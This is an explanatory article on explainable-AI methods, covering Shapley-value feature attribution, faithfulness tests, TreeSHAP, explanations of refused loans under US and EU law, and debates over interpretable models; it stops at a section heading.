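# Explainable AI methods and their limits: which learning algorithms can be explained, and how faithfully

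## What explanation methods do and which models they were built for

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of computer science that tries to help people understand what a machine-learning system does and why it produced a particular output. Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso coined the name in 2004, in a paper on a system for small-unit military tactics. Interest grew in the second half of the 2010s along with deep learning, because people cannot tell why a neural network made a decision by reading the millions of learned numbers inside it. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation as a presentation of some aspect of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms a human can understand. This deliberately broad definition covers both methods that trace a model's internal calculations and methods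 that only use its inputs and outputs.

### Learning algorithms, models and kinds of explanation

A learning algorithm is different from the model it produces, although people often conflate the two. Suppose a bank has records of ten thousand past loans, each listing the borrower's income and debts and whether the borrower repaid. The learning algorithm is the procedure that adjusts a function until its outputs fit those records. The model is the resulting function, which the bank applies to new customers. Here $f$ denotes the model, $x$ one applicant's data and $f(x)$ the output, perhaps a probability of default. Nearly every explanation method takes $f$ as given and does not explain why the algorithm produced this function rather than another that might have fitted the records equally well. Methods that look for the training examples with the most influence on an output are a partial exception.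 In practice, then, asking whether random forests are explainable means asking about the models that the random-forest algorithm produces.

Researchers sort learning algorithms by what they learn from. In supervised learning, every example comes with the right answer, and the task is classification if the answer is a category and regression if it is a number. In unsupervised learning, the examples have no answers. A clustering algorithm, for instance, groups customers by similarity alone. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, such as a game, and collects rewards. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the agent's goal as maximizing cumulative reward by learning an optimal policy. A policy is the function the agent uses to choose its next action. To explain such agents, researchers use some methods developed for reinforcement learning and others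 first developed for classifiers.

Some models, such as a five-line rule list or a small decision tree, are interpretable by design. They need no separate explanation method because the structure that makes the prediction also explains it. In the notation of Nauta and colleagues, such a model has $e = f$, where $e$ is the explanation method and $f$ is the predictive model. They also cite Lipton's caution that a model can be open to inspection line by line and still be too big for anyone to hold in mind. For other models, developers can apply post-hoc explanation methods after training.

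A local explanation covers one output, such as a refused loan, while a global explanation covers the whole model, for example by ranking the features that matter most across all applicants. Methods also differ in how much access to the model they need. Model-agnostic methods need only its inputs and outputs. LIME, the best-known example, fits a simple surrogate model to the complex model's behaviour near one input. Model-specific methods use the model's internals. Some of them work only on neural networks because they need gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each input changes. The SHAP toolbox includes both a model-agnostic explainer and a model-specific one that uses the structure of decision trees.

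Explanations also differ in form. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, sort them into five types:

- feature attributions, which give each input feature a number for its share in the output;
- concept explanations, which use larger units such as a visual pattern;
- example explanations, including counterfactuals, which show the smallest change to an input that would change the output;
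- surrogate models;
- explanations in ordinary language.

Feature attribution is the commonest type, and most of the theory concerns it.

### Feature attribution and the Shapley value

A feature-attribution method takes a model and an input with $d$ features and returns $d$ numbers, $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$. A positive number credits the feature with raising the output, and a negative one with lowering it. Raising it compared with what, though? Every such method needs a baseline $x'$, an input or set of inputs that stands for the features being absent. As Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list them, common choices include a row of zeros, the population average, random draws from the training data and, for a photograph, a blurred copy of it. Many methods then aim for completeness, which requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the output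 and the output at the baseline:

$$\phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_d = f(x) - f(x').$$

Completeness fixes the total and leaves the division open. The most influential rule for the division comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for sharing out the proceeds of cooperation among players. Here the players are features. Let $N$ be the set of all features and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in a subset $S$ are present. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

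$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

The bracket at the end is the marginal contribution of feature $i$, the amount by which the output changes when $i$ is added to the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The formula therefore gives the average change in output from adding $i$, taken over every order in which the features can be added. Computing it requires evaluating $v$ on every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each new feature.

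An example with two features can be worked by hand. The logical function AND outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and OR outputs 1 if at least one is. The input is $(1,1)$, the baseline is $(0,0)$, and a missing feature takes its baseline value. Both functions output 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so each has one unit of credit to divide between the two features.

With AND, adding the first feature leaves the output at 0, and adding the second raises it to 1. Each feature comes second in one of the two orders, so each receives $\tfrac{1}{2}(0 + 1) = \tfrac{1}{2}$. With OR, adding the first feature raises the output to 1, and adding the second changes nothing. Each feature comes first in one of the two orders, so each again receives $\tfrac{1}{2}$.

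The explanations for AND and OR are identical, but the functions respond differently when one feature is removed. Setting the first input to 0 lowers AND from 1 to 0 but leaves OR at 1. An applicant who read "one half each" could not tell from those numbers whether fixing one problem would change the decision. Both functions treat their two inputs alike, so any method that satisfies completeness and gives interchangeable features equal credit must assign one half to each, whether or not it averages over orders.

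Defining the value function $v$ involves a second choice, which is how to handle absent features. Sarpong and Commey distinguish an interventional version, which replaces absent features with reference values regardless of the present ones, from a conditional version, which averages over the inputs that match the present features. The two coincide only when the features are statistically independent. For example, suppose a model outputs its first feature and ignores its second, in a population where the two features are always equal and are 1 half the time. For a person with both at 1, the interventional Shapley values are $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and 0, and the conditional ones are $\tfrac{1}{4}$ and $\tfrac{1}{4}$. The interventional values reflect which features the model uses. The conditional values give half the credit to a feature the model ignores, because knowing that feature helps predict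 the output. Both pairs are correct Shapley values, so a reader given only "the SHAP values" has to guess which kind they are.

The differences are larger between methods. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction, where 1 means identical rankings of the features and 0 means no relation. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions and that authors should publish these along with the numbers.

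### Faithfulness, plausibility and three tests

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model does, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a person. It can easily be one without the other. For example, a heat map over a chest scan might highlight the hospital's label in the corner of the image. The model may have learned to use the label, in which case the map is faithful and reveals a fault in the model, or the model may use the lungs, in which case the map is wrong. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that inspecting the map cannot distinguish these cases. The same is true of a map that highlights the tumour, which may reassure a doctor about a model that works some other way. This matters in practice because people tend to accept a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation, often without looking closely at the explanation.

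Automatic tests of faithfulness try to take human taste out of the judgement. Most of them alter the input and watch the output. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, set out three common ones in a shared notation. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for the output under explanation, such as the probability of the class it predicted. The first test, infidelity, comes from Yeh and colleagues. It draws a random perturbation $I$ from a distribution $\mu$, subtracts it from the input, and compares the change in score that the attributions predict with the change that takes place:

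$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I \sim \mu}\Bigl\{\bigl(\phi^{\top} I - (s(x) - s(x - I))\bigr)^2\Bigr\}.$$

Here $\phi^{\top} I$ is the sum of the attributions, each multiplied by how much its feature changed. A lower score is better, and zero means the attributions predicted every change in the model's output exactly.

DeYoung and colleagues devised the other two for explanations that pick out a set $R$ of important features, such as a few words in a sentence. To apply them to attributions, researchers usually let $R$ be the few features with the highest scores.

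$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x_{\text{only } R})$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x_{\text{without } R})$$

Sufficiency measures how much the score falls when we delete every feature except the chosen ones, $R$. A small fall is good because it means $R$ was enough to support the output. Comprehensiveness measures how much the score falls when we delete only $R$, so a large fall is good because it shows that the model depended on those features.

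The table shows this difference for AND and OR. Deleting a feature means setting it to 0, the score is the function's output, and $R$ contains only the first feature. For infidelity, each perturbation deletes one feature, chosen with equal probability.

| At input (1,1) | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of each feature | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Output after deleting the first feature | 0 | 1 |
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 1/4 | 1/4 |
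| Sufficiency of the first feature (lower is better) | 1 | 0 |
| Comprehensiveness of the first feature (higher is better) | 1 | 0 |

The first feature is a perfect explanation of OR and a useless one of AND when measured by sufficiency, and the reverse when measured by comprehensiveness. For infidelity, the Shapley values imply that removing either feature changes the output by one half. The true change is 1 for AND and 0 for OR, so the error is one half in both cases. Attributions of 1 and 1 for AND, or 0 and 0 for OR, would reduce infidelity to zero, but they would add up to 2 or 0 and violate completeness. If the perturbation instead deletes both features together, the Shapley values have zero infidelity. The result therefore depends on the perturbation distribution $\mu$, which the evaluator has to choose.

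Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these three tests can rank a pair of explanations of the same output in opposite orders. They attribute the conflict to differences in what the tests compare, which responses they count in an explanation's favour and how they combine the results. They argue that the purpose of the explanation must determine those choices, for example when the law requires a lender to give reasons for refusing a loan. They also cite a harsher judgement by others that some of these measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Deletion is another weakness, because an applicant with zero income and a large mortgage, or a sentence missing half its words, may be unlike anything in the training data, and the model's response to such an input may reveal little about how the model normally works. A low score is still informative if the reader knows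 what the test measures.

### Four questions for every case

LIME, a model-agnostic method, can run on any model that accepts inputs and returns numbers, including a decision tree, a neural network or a program whose internals nobody has seen. But running a method on a model is not enough to explain it, so we need to define the sense in which researchers have explained only a few classes of model.

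The puzzle goes away once "can anyone explain this model?" is split into four questions.

1. Can anyone run the method on this model?
2. Can anyone compute the answer that the method defines, or only estimate it?
3. Does that answer match what the model does?
4. Can anyone check the match?

A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the next. For the Shapley values of AND, the answer to the first two is yes, because a few lines of arithmetic give the values exactly. The answer to the third depends on how a reader interprets them. One half each is correct as a fair division of credit but wrong as a prediction of what happens when a single feature is removed, and more computing power would not fix that.

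The fourth question is separate from the third because an explanation may be faithful without anyone being able to know it. The functions AND and OR each have four possible inputs, so a reader can check them all. No one can do this for a large model, and its true reasons are what the explanation was supposed to supply. Dembinsky and colleagues identify this missing ground truth as a basic obstacle to evaluation. One way around it is to try the method on a model whose workings are already known, which Nauta and colleagues call the white box check. Another is to build artificial data that force the model to reason in a known way, and to confirm from near-perfect accuracy that it has learned to do so before testing the method. These tests can show that a method is able to succeed, but they don't guarantee that it has succeeded on the model someone needs explained. A customer who sees only the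 outputs of a company's model also cannot run the tests that need its internals.

### Where the research has gone

Research on explanation methods has concentrated in a few areas, although model-agnostic methods could in principle be applied to every kind of machine learning. Nauta and colleagues started with 606 papers from twelve leading computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020 and found 312 that introduced an explanation method. Feature importance was the most common type of explanation, and most methods explained single predictions rather than whole models. These counts are dated because they stop before language models became the centre of the field.

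*Recent Applications of Explainable AI (XAI)* (2024) reviewed 512 journal articles that applied these methods, published between January 2021 and February 2024. Health was the largest field of application. Neural networks appeared in 59 per cent of the articles, tree-based models in 37 per cent, support vector machines in 11 per cent, and linear or logistic regression in 9 per cent; one article can use several models. Classification was the learning task in 70 per cent of the articles, regression in 21 per cent, clustering in 4 per cent, and reinforcement learning in 1 per cent, or about five articles.

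The choice of method depended on the kind of data. Studies of tabular data often used SHAP and LIME, while studies of images often used gradient-based heat maps. The trade article *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging Faces Validation Gap* describes a 2026 review of 371 publications on cancer imaging, where post-hoc explanations also dominate.

This pattern partly reflects the models' popularity rather than anything special about explaining them. *Recent Applications of Explainable AI (XAI)* notes that the mix of models in the articles it reviews resembles that in machine learning generally. Of those articles, 79 per cent used post-hoc methods, 12 per cent used models interpretable by design, and the rest used both. The true gap is probably smaller, because researchers who fit a decision tree or a logistic regression often do not think to call it explainable AI. That habit is a less plausible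 explanation for the shortage of work on clustering and reinforcement learning.

Estimates of how often explanations are tested vary with the survey and what it counts. Of the 312 papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed, 58 per cent tested their explanations quantitatively, 22 per cent ran a study with human subjects and 33 per cent only showed a few examples that looked good. That was an improvement on the 190 studies from 1990 to 2017 that Nunes and Jannach reviewed, of which only 21 per cent had any evaluation beyond toy examples. But the 58 per cent figure overstates how thoroughly explanations are tested, because 73 papers measured only one property, often agreement with what people already believed, which is a form of plausibility.

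People who apply explanation methods test them much less than the people who invent them. Of the 512 application articles, more than 58 per cent did not evaluate the explanations at all, 20 per cent relied on anecdotal evidence, about 19 per cent used a quantitative measure, and around 8 per cent asked experts in the field. These articles are about cancer, credit and intrusion detection, where somebody might act on the explanation. Some studies in medicine do test explanations with users. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) classified the methods in 51 papers as post-hoc, while 23 papers drew the explanation from the model's own structure and 20 explained the data. Only four of the papers compared different explanation methods.

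Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report the lowest figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Of 18,254 papers, they found 128, or 0.7 per cent, that tested an explanation on people. This is best read as a minimum, because they first narrowed the papers to 253 with a keyword search of titles and abstracts, which would have excluded any user study not mentioned there in the expected words. They allow that the search may have missed nine in ten such studies, which would raise the share to 7 per cent. Nauta and colleagues, who read the papers in their sample, found 22 per cent, though the sample was much smaller and more selective. Many of the 128 studies were also weak. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and some only asked participants to answer yes or no to whether they found the output explainable.

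The newest work shows little sign of having caught up. In August 2026, *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) still described evaluation with humans as underused. *Position* (2026), which used a language model to review 617 explainability papers, found that 77 per cent proposed a new method and 11 per cent contained any formal definition of what an explanation should achieve. Without a stated aim, it is unclear what a test should measure. The exact percentages deserve some caution because a language model read the papers, but a gap that large would survive a fair number of misreadings.

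Many tests of explanations exist, especially for feature attributions. Dembinsky and colleagues collected evaluation measures from 362 publications and merged them into 41 groups, of which 18 directly target faithfulness. Few come with a threshold that a developer could use to judge whether a score is good enough. Of the 41 groups, 25 apply to feature attributions, while 11 have been used directly for surrogate models and 6 for concept explanations. Only 2 have been used directly for explanations in ordinary language, such as those a chatbot gives when a user asks for its reasons, although Dembinsky and colleagues think that 15 more could be adapted.

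## Explaining a refused loan with linear models and decision trees

Explanation methods suit lending well because a credit model uses a few dozen numbers, most of which the applicant can understand, and some lenders' models fit on one page. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant who has used 80 per cent of her credit limit, made one late payment in the past two years and opened her first account a year ago. The reasons the bank can truthfully give her depend on which model it used and on several choices the model does not determine.

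### Models that a person can read

A scorecard is a linear model in which each feature earns points and the bank approves anyone whose total reaches a pass mark. In this invented example, the pass mark is 120 and the applicant has 80. She can check the addition herself, but it doesn't single out a reason for the refusal, because all three features earned her fewer points than they could have. To rank them, the bank has to compare her with other applicants. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the federal rules on credit refusals, and its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, describes two acceptable comparisons. The bank can look for the features on which she fell furthest below the average of applicants at or slightly above the pass mark, or furthest below the average of all applicants.

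| Feature | Her points | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of credit limit used | 15 | 40 | 34 |
| Late payments | 45 | 52 | 66 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Total | 80 | 122 | 145 |

Compared with people who narrowly passed, the refused applicant falls short by 25 points on credit use, 10 on history and 7 on late payments. A bank that gives two reasons would name credit use and history. Compared with all applicants, she falls short by 25 points on history, 21 on late payments and 19 on credit use, so the bank would name history and late payments instead. Both lists are accurate, and the commentary allows either.

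These shortfalls are Shapley values with the sign reversed. In any model that adds up separate functions of single features, $f(x) = g_1(x_1) + \dots + g_d(x_d)$, switching feature $i$ from a baseline applicant's value to hers changes the output by the same amount whichever features have already switched. Every order therefore gives the same answer, and the interventional Shapley value is

$$\phi_i = g_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[g_i(X'_i)\bigr],$$

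where $X'$ is a random applicant from the comparison group. The commentary's two methods differ only in the baseline.

Suppose the bank instead uses a small decision tree, which first tests whether the credit history is shorter than two years. If it is, the tree refuses anyone using more than 70 per cent of their credit limit. If it is longer, the tree refuses only people who are over 70 per cent and also have a late payment. Everyone else gets the loan. The applicant's path is "short history, high credit use, refuse". This is a complete and exact record of the computation, but it is less useful as advice because it leaves out her late payment. With a longer history alone, she would still have been refused because of that payment. Lower credit use would have got her the loan.

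Generalized additive models, which Hastie and Tibshirani introduced in the 1980s, keep the scorecard's addition but replace its steps with curves. Each feature has a curve that a reader can plot, and the model adds up the curves' values for the applicant. In credit the sum is usually the log-odds of default, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of default. Say the constant is −3.0 and the curves add 1.2 for the applicant's credit use, 0.6 for her short history and 0.4 for the late payment. The total of −0.8 corresponds to a 31 per cent chance of default, and the bank refuses anyone above 20 per cent. If she cut her credit use to 40 per cent, where the curve's value is 0.1, the total would be −1.9 and the probability 13 per cent, so she would pass. If only the late payment were removed, the probability would be 23 per cent and she would still fail.

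Plotting the curves can also expose a mistake in what the model learned. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model of the risk of dying from pneumonia in which asthma lowered the risk. Hospitals had sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and their good outcomes made asthma look protective. Because the model was additive, the researchers could see the asthma term and remove it.

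### Boosted trees and TreeSHAP

Many lenders prefer gradient-boosted trees, which are often more accurate on tables of data. The learning algorithm starts from a constant guess, fits a small tree to the remaining errors, and adds a fraction of that tree's output to the guess. It repeats the last two steps hundreds of times. A person can read any one of the trees but not the sum of five hundred, so the bank needs a post-hoc method to explain a refusal.

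Computing Shapley values directly for a model with thirty features would mean running it on about a billion subsets of the features. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) avoided this in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* with the TreeSHAP algorithm, whose running time is proportional to $TLD^2$, where $T$ is the number of trees, $L$ the largest number of leaves in a tree and $D$ the greatest depth. For 500 trees with 64 leaves and depth 6, that product is about 1.2 million.

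Two facts make the saving possible. The Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values, so the algorithm can treat each tree separately. (An ensemble that decides by majority vote has no such shortcut, and exact values for it are computationally hard.) Within a tree, each leaf needs only a short calculation, which is easiest to follow in the interventional version with a single baseline applicant. Imagine a mixed applicant who has some of the refused woman's values and some of the baseline's. Let $a$ be the number of features whose tests on the way to a given leaf only the refused woman passes, and $b$ the number whose tests only the baseline passes. The mixed applicant reaches that leaf only when all of the $a$ features have her values and all of the $b$ features still have the baseline's. If the leaf's output is $w$, it therefore contributes

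$$\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}\,w \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}\,w$$

to each of the $a$ features and each of the $b$ features respectively. Features whose tests both people pass get nothing, and if there is a feature whose tests both fail, the leaf contributes nothing at all.

Two leaves in the small tree above lead to refusal. A refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0, and the baseline is someone with a long history, low credit use and no late payments. At the first leaf, only the applicant passes the tests on history and credit use, so those two features get ½ each. At the second leaf, only the applicant passes the tests on credit use and late payments, and only the baseline passes the one on history. Credit use and late payments therefore get ⅙ each, and history gets −⅓. The totals of ⅔ for credit use, ⅙ for history and ⅙ for late payments add up to 1, as completeness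 requires.

| Account of the same refusal | Credit use | Short history | Late payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| On her path through the tree | yes | yes | no |
| Shapley value, baseline with a clean record | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Shapley value, baseline with high credit use but otherwise clean | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Improving this feature alone wins approval | yes | no | no |

The arithmetic is exact in every row, and the tree would approve both baseline applicants. When the refused woman is compared with the second, who also has high credit use, the explanation doesn't list credit use as a reason for her refusal, even though lowering her credit use is the only single change that would have got her the loan.

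The original TreeSHAP needs no baseline applicants. When a feature is absent, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training examples that went each way. The SHAP toolbox can still run in this mode when the user supplies no background data. The weights depend on how the tree is laid out. Suppose a tree refuses only people with both high credit use and a short history. Half of all applicants have each problem, and 80 per cent have both or neither. For someone with both problems, a tree that tests credit use first attributes 0.45 to credit use and 0.15 to history. A tree that tests history first makes the same decisions but reverses these values. Interventional averaging over all applicants gives 0.3 to each feature, whichever test comes first.

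### Correlated features

Applicants' financial features are rarely independent, so interventional and conditional averaging usually assign those features different values. Suppose a model's risk score equals an applicant's credit use and does not depend on a second feature, the number of recent loan applications. Both features are standardized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and they follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8. An applicant with standardized values of 1.0 for credit use and 1.5 for recent applications has a risk score of 1.

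Changing the number of applications never changes the output, so under interventional averaging credit use gets 1 and applications get 0. Under conditional averaging, the expected score is 0 with nothing known and 1 with credit use known. With only the number of applications known, it is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, because people who apply for many loans tend to have high credit use. With both known, it is 1 again. The two orders then give

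$$\phi_{\text{credit use}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(1-0)+(1-1.2)\bigr] = 0.4, \qquad \phi_{\text{applications}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(1.2-0)+(1-1)\bigr] = 0.6.$$

The top reason given for her score is now a feature that the model does not use, so her score would not change if she stopped applying for loans.

Interventional averaging is not always the right choice. Like the deletion tests, it can run the model on unrealistic combinations of features, such as ten recent applications and no debt. Conditional averaging stays within realistic combinations, but Sarpong and Commey note that the conditional averages must be estimated, which adds a second source of error. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice should depend on the purpose. An applicant who wants to know what moved her score needs the interventional version, while a biologist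 looking for genes related to a disease may prefer the conditional one. Conditional averaging can also help auditors, because it can give credit to a protected characteristic that is not an input to the model when another feature acts as a proxy for it. Neither version shows that changing a feature would make the applicant more likely to repay. Sarpong and Commey point out that attributions support causal claims only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that authors rarely state these assumptions.

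### What the law requires

US law limits some of these choices. Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender that refuses credit must usually send the applicant an adverse action notice within 30 days that either gives specific reasons or tells her that she can ask for them. The lender cannot just say that she failed to reach the qualifying score or cite internal policy. The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor", and naming the recent applications in the example above seems inconsistent with that requirement. The lender must disclose a principal reason, such as the age of a car, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. But it need not say how the factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is enough. The regulation sets no fixed number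 of reasons, though according to its commentary more than four are unlikely to help.

The CFPB explained what this meant for machine learning in two circulars. In Circular 2022-03, it said that the duty applied in full to decisions made with complex algorithms. In Circular 2023-03, it addressed whether lenders using AI could rely on the checklist in the bureau's sample forms "even when those sample reasons do not accurately or specifically identify the reasons" (CFPB, 2023). The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The duty itself comes from the statute and the regulation, and Shanklin and colleagues point out that the withdrawal changed neither.

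A larger change followed in April 2026, when the CFPB published a rule removing the "effects test" from Regulation B (National Law Review, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*). Under that test, a lending practice could count as discrimination because of its results, even without intent. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026 (Mondaq, *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, 2026). The notice requirements stayed in place and arguably matter more now, since notices are partly meant to deter intentional discrimination by making lenders state their grounds, and an inaccurate notice would let a lender hide them. Some states are adding their own duties. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from January 2027 banks in Colorado must disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data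 the AI used to refuse them and offer a way to correct mistakes.

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether that meant an explanation of the individual decision, until the EU Court of Justice largely settled the point on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led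 to a different result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the customer's interest against the company's.

The court's suggestion is a counterfactual, whereas the US commentary describes a ranking. For the small tree, the counterfactual would be that the applicant would have been approved with credit use below 70 per cent. A US notice based on the second baseline in the table could omit credit use.

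Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including the credit scoring of individuals, but only where other EU law does not already provide the right. The 2024 text made Article 86 applicable from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law then postponed the duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it protects only people affected by systems the Act classes as high-risk, so it is doubtful how much a loan applicant can use it before then.

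### How one bank's procedure chooses reasons

Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure for writing adverse action notices. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed the procedure, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure first groups related features into factors that an applicant would recognize, such as combining several measures of past borrowing into "credit history". It then compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and uses Baseline Shapley (B-Shap), the single-baseline version of the Shapley value, to divide the difference in log-odds among the factors. The factors with the largest shares become the stated reasons.

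The study examined whether the law and the purposes of a notice justify two of the procedure's choices. The first is the reference profile, and here the law and those purposes support a fairly clear answer. A notice explains why the bank refused someone it might have approved, and it should help her see where she fell short, so the reference should sit close to the line between approval and refusal. The commentary's comparison with people who narrowly passed supports the same conclusion. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference and discusses using the nearest point on the decision boundary, but its published illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every predictor. This is a demanding standard, which no real applicant may meet on every predictor at once.

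The second choice is how to treat factors that act together, and Shanklin and colleagues do not say which treatment is best. They imagine an applicant whose short history and high credit use together raise the log-odds of default by 4, though neither has any effect without the other. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. B-Shap splits the joint effect evenly, assigning 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the bank had recorded her credit use wrongly, she would have no reason to check it based on the notice.

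Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would work in this case but fail when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty. Fixing only one would then change nothing, so neither would get any credit. This is again the difference between AND and OR. The regulation requires the principal reasons but does not specify how to divide a joint effect. A bank that uses Shapley values therefore has to argue that "principal" means having the largest share of responsibility. The study argues from legal texts and constructed cases, so it does not show how often real notices would change.

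### Rudin's argument and the replies to it

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks lenders should avoid most of these problems by not using black-box models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful, because it would then be equivalent to the original model and make it unnecessary. A surrogate that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and those people cannot tell. She also rejects the assumption that interpretability reduces accuracy, at least for structured data with meaningful features. She cites a list of three rules based on age, sex and prior offences. On data from one Florida county, it predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use.

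The first part of Rudin's argument applies most strongly to surrogates. TreeSHAP's values don't have that kind of error, because they match their definition exactly. But a few numbers cannot describe how hundreds of trees respond to every combination of features, so the applicant may draw a false conclusion from correct values. A weaker version of Rudin's point still holds: an explanation much smaller than the model must leave something out, and the bank chooses what to omit.

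The evidence on accuracy mostly favours her. Boosted trees are hard to beat on tabular data. In *Why Do Tree-Based Models Still Outperform Deep Learning on Typical Tabular Data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared tree ensembles with neural networks on 45 datasets, and the trees were generally more accurate on datasets of around 10,000 examples. Additive models come close to the accuracy of boosted trees. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) tested seven kinds of additive model against seven common alternatives on twenty datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The old linear scorecard is less accurate. In *Benchmarking State-of-the-Art Classification Algorithms for Credit Scoring*, Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues (2015) tried 41 classifiers on eight credit datasets, and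 several predicted default significantly better than logistic regression.

A lender that moves from a scorecard to boosted trees may gain accuracy, but an additive model may capture most of that gain. A small improvement across millions of loans is worth a lot of money, and benchmarks cannot show whether the remaining gain matters to a particular bank. The bank can find out by fitting boosted trees and an additive model to its own records. That comparison is much harder for images and text, where single pixels and words mean little and models designed to be interpretable, such as the language model Steerling-8B, are still experimental.

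A readable model may also help its readers less than expected. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to predict apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who saw a simple, transparent model were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because the extra detail overloaded them. This suggests that publishing a model isn't enough to get people to catch its errors, though the participants were laypeople estimating apartment prices, and a credit auditor with a week to study the model might do better.

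Interpretable models also leave open which model the bank should have chosen. Leo Breiman, in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. He imagined choosing the best five of thirty variables for a linear regression. There are about 140,000 possible sets, and many may predict almost equally well while telling different stories about which variables matter. Researchers now define the Rashomon set as all models in a class $\mathcal{F}$ whose loss $L$, a measure of prediction error, is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best:

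$$R(\varepsilon) = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} L(g) + \varepsilon\}.$$

Rudin sees a large Rashomon set as an advantage, because the more models predict well, the more likely it is that one of them is simple. But it also means that the reason a refused applicant receives can depend on which model the bank chose. Suppose 98 per cent of applicants have either both high credit use and frequent loan applications or neither. One bank refuses people for high credit use and another for frequent applications. The two models' accuracy can differ by at most two percentage points, yet an applicant with both problems gets a different reason from each bank, and each reason is faithful to that bank's model. If the two features always coincided, conditional averaging would give both models identical explanations, because it cannot distinguish models that agree on all the data.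 Interventional averaging would give them different explanations, but it could not show which model a bank should have chosen.

With small trees, a bank can at least see how much its choice of tree affects the decision. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm that lists every small tree within a chosen margin of the best. If nearly all of them refuse the applicant because of her credit use, that reason has a firm basis in the lending data. If half of them would have approved her, the bank's choice of tree was one of the reasons for her refusal, though an adverse action notice would not list it.

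## Which models allow Shapley values to be computed exactly

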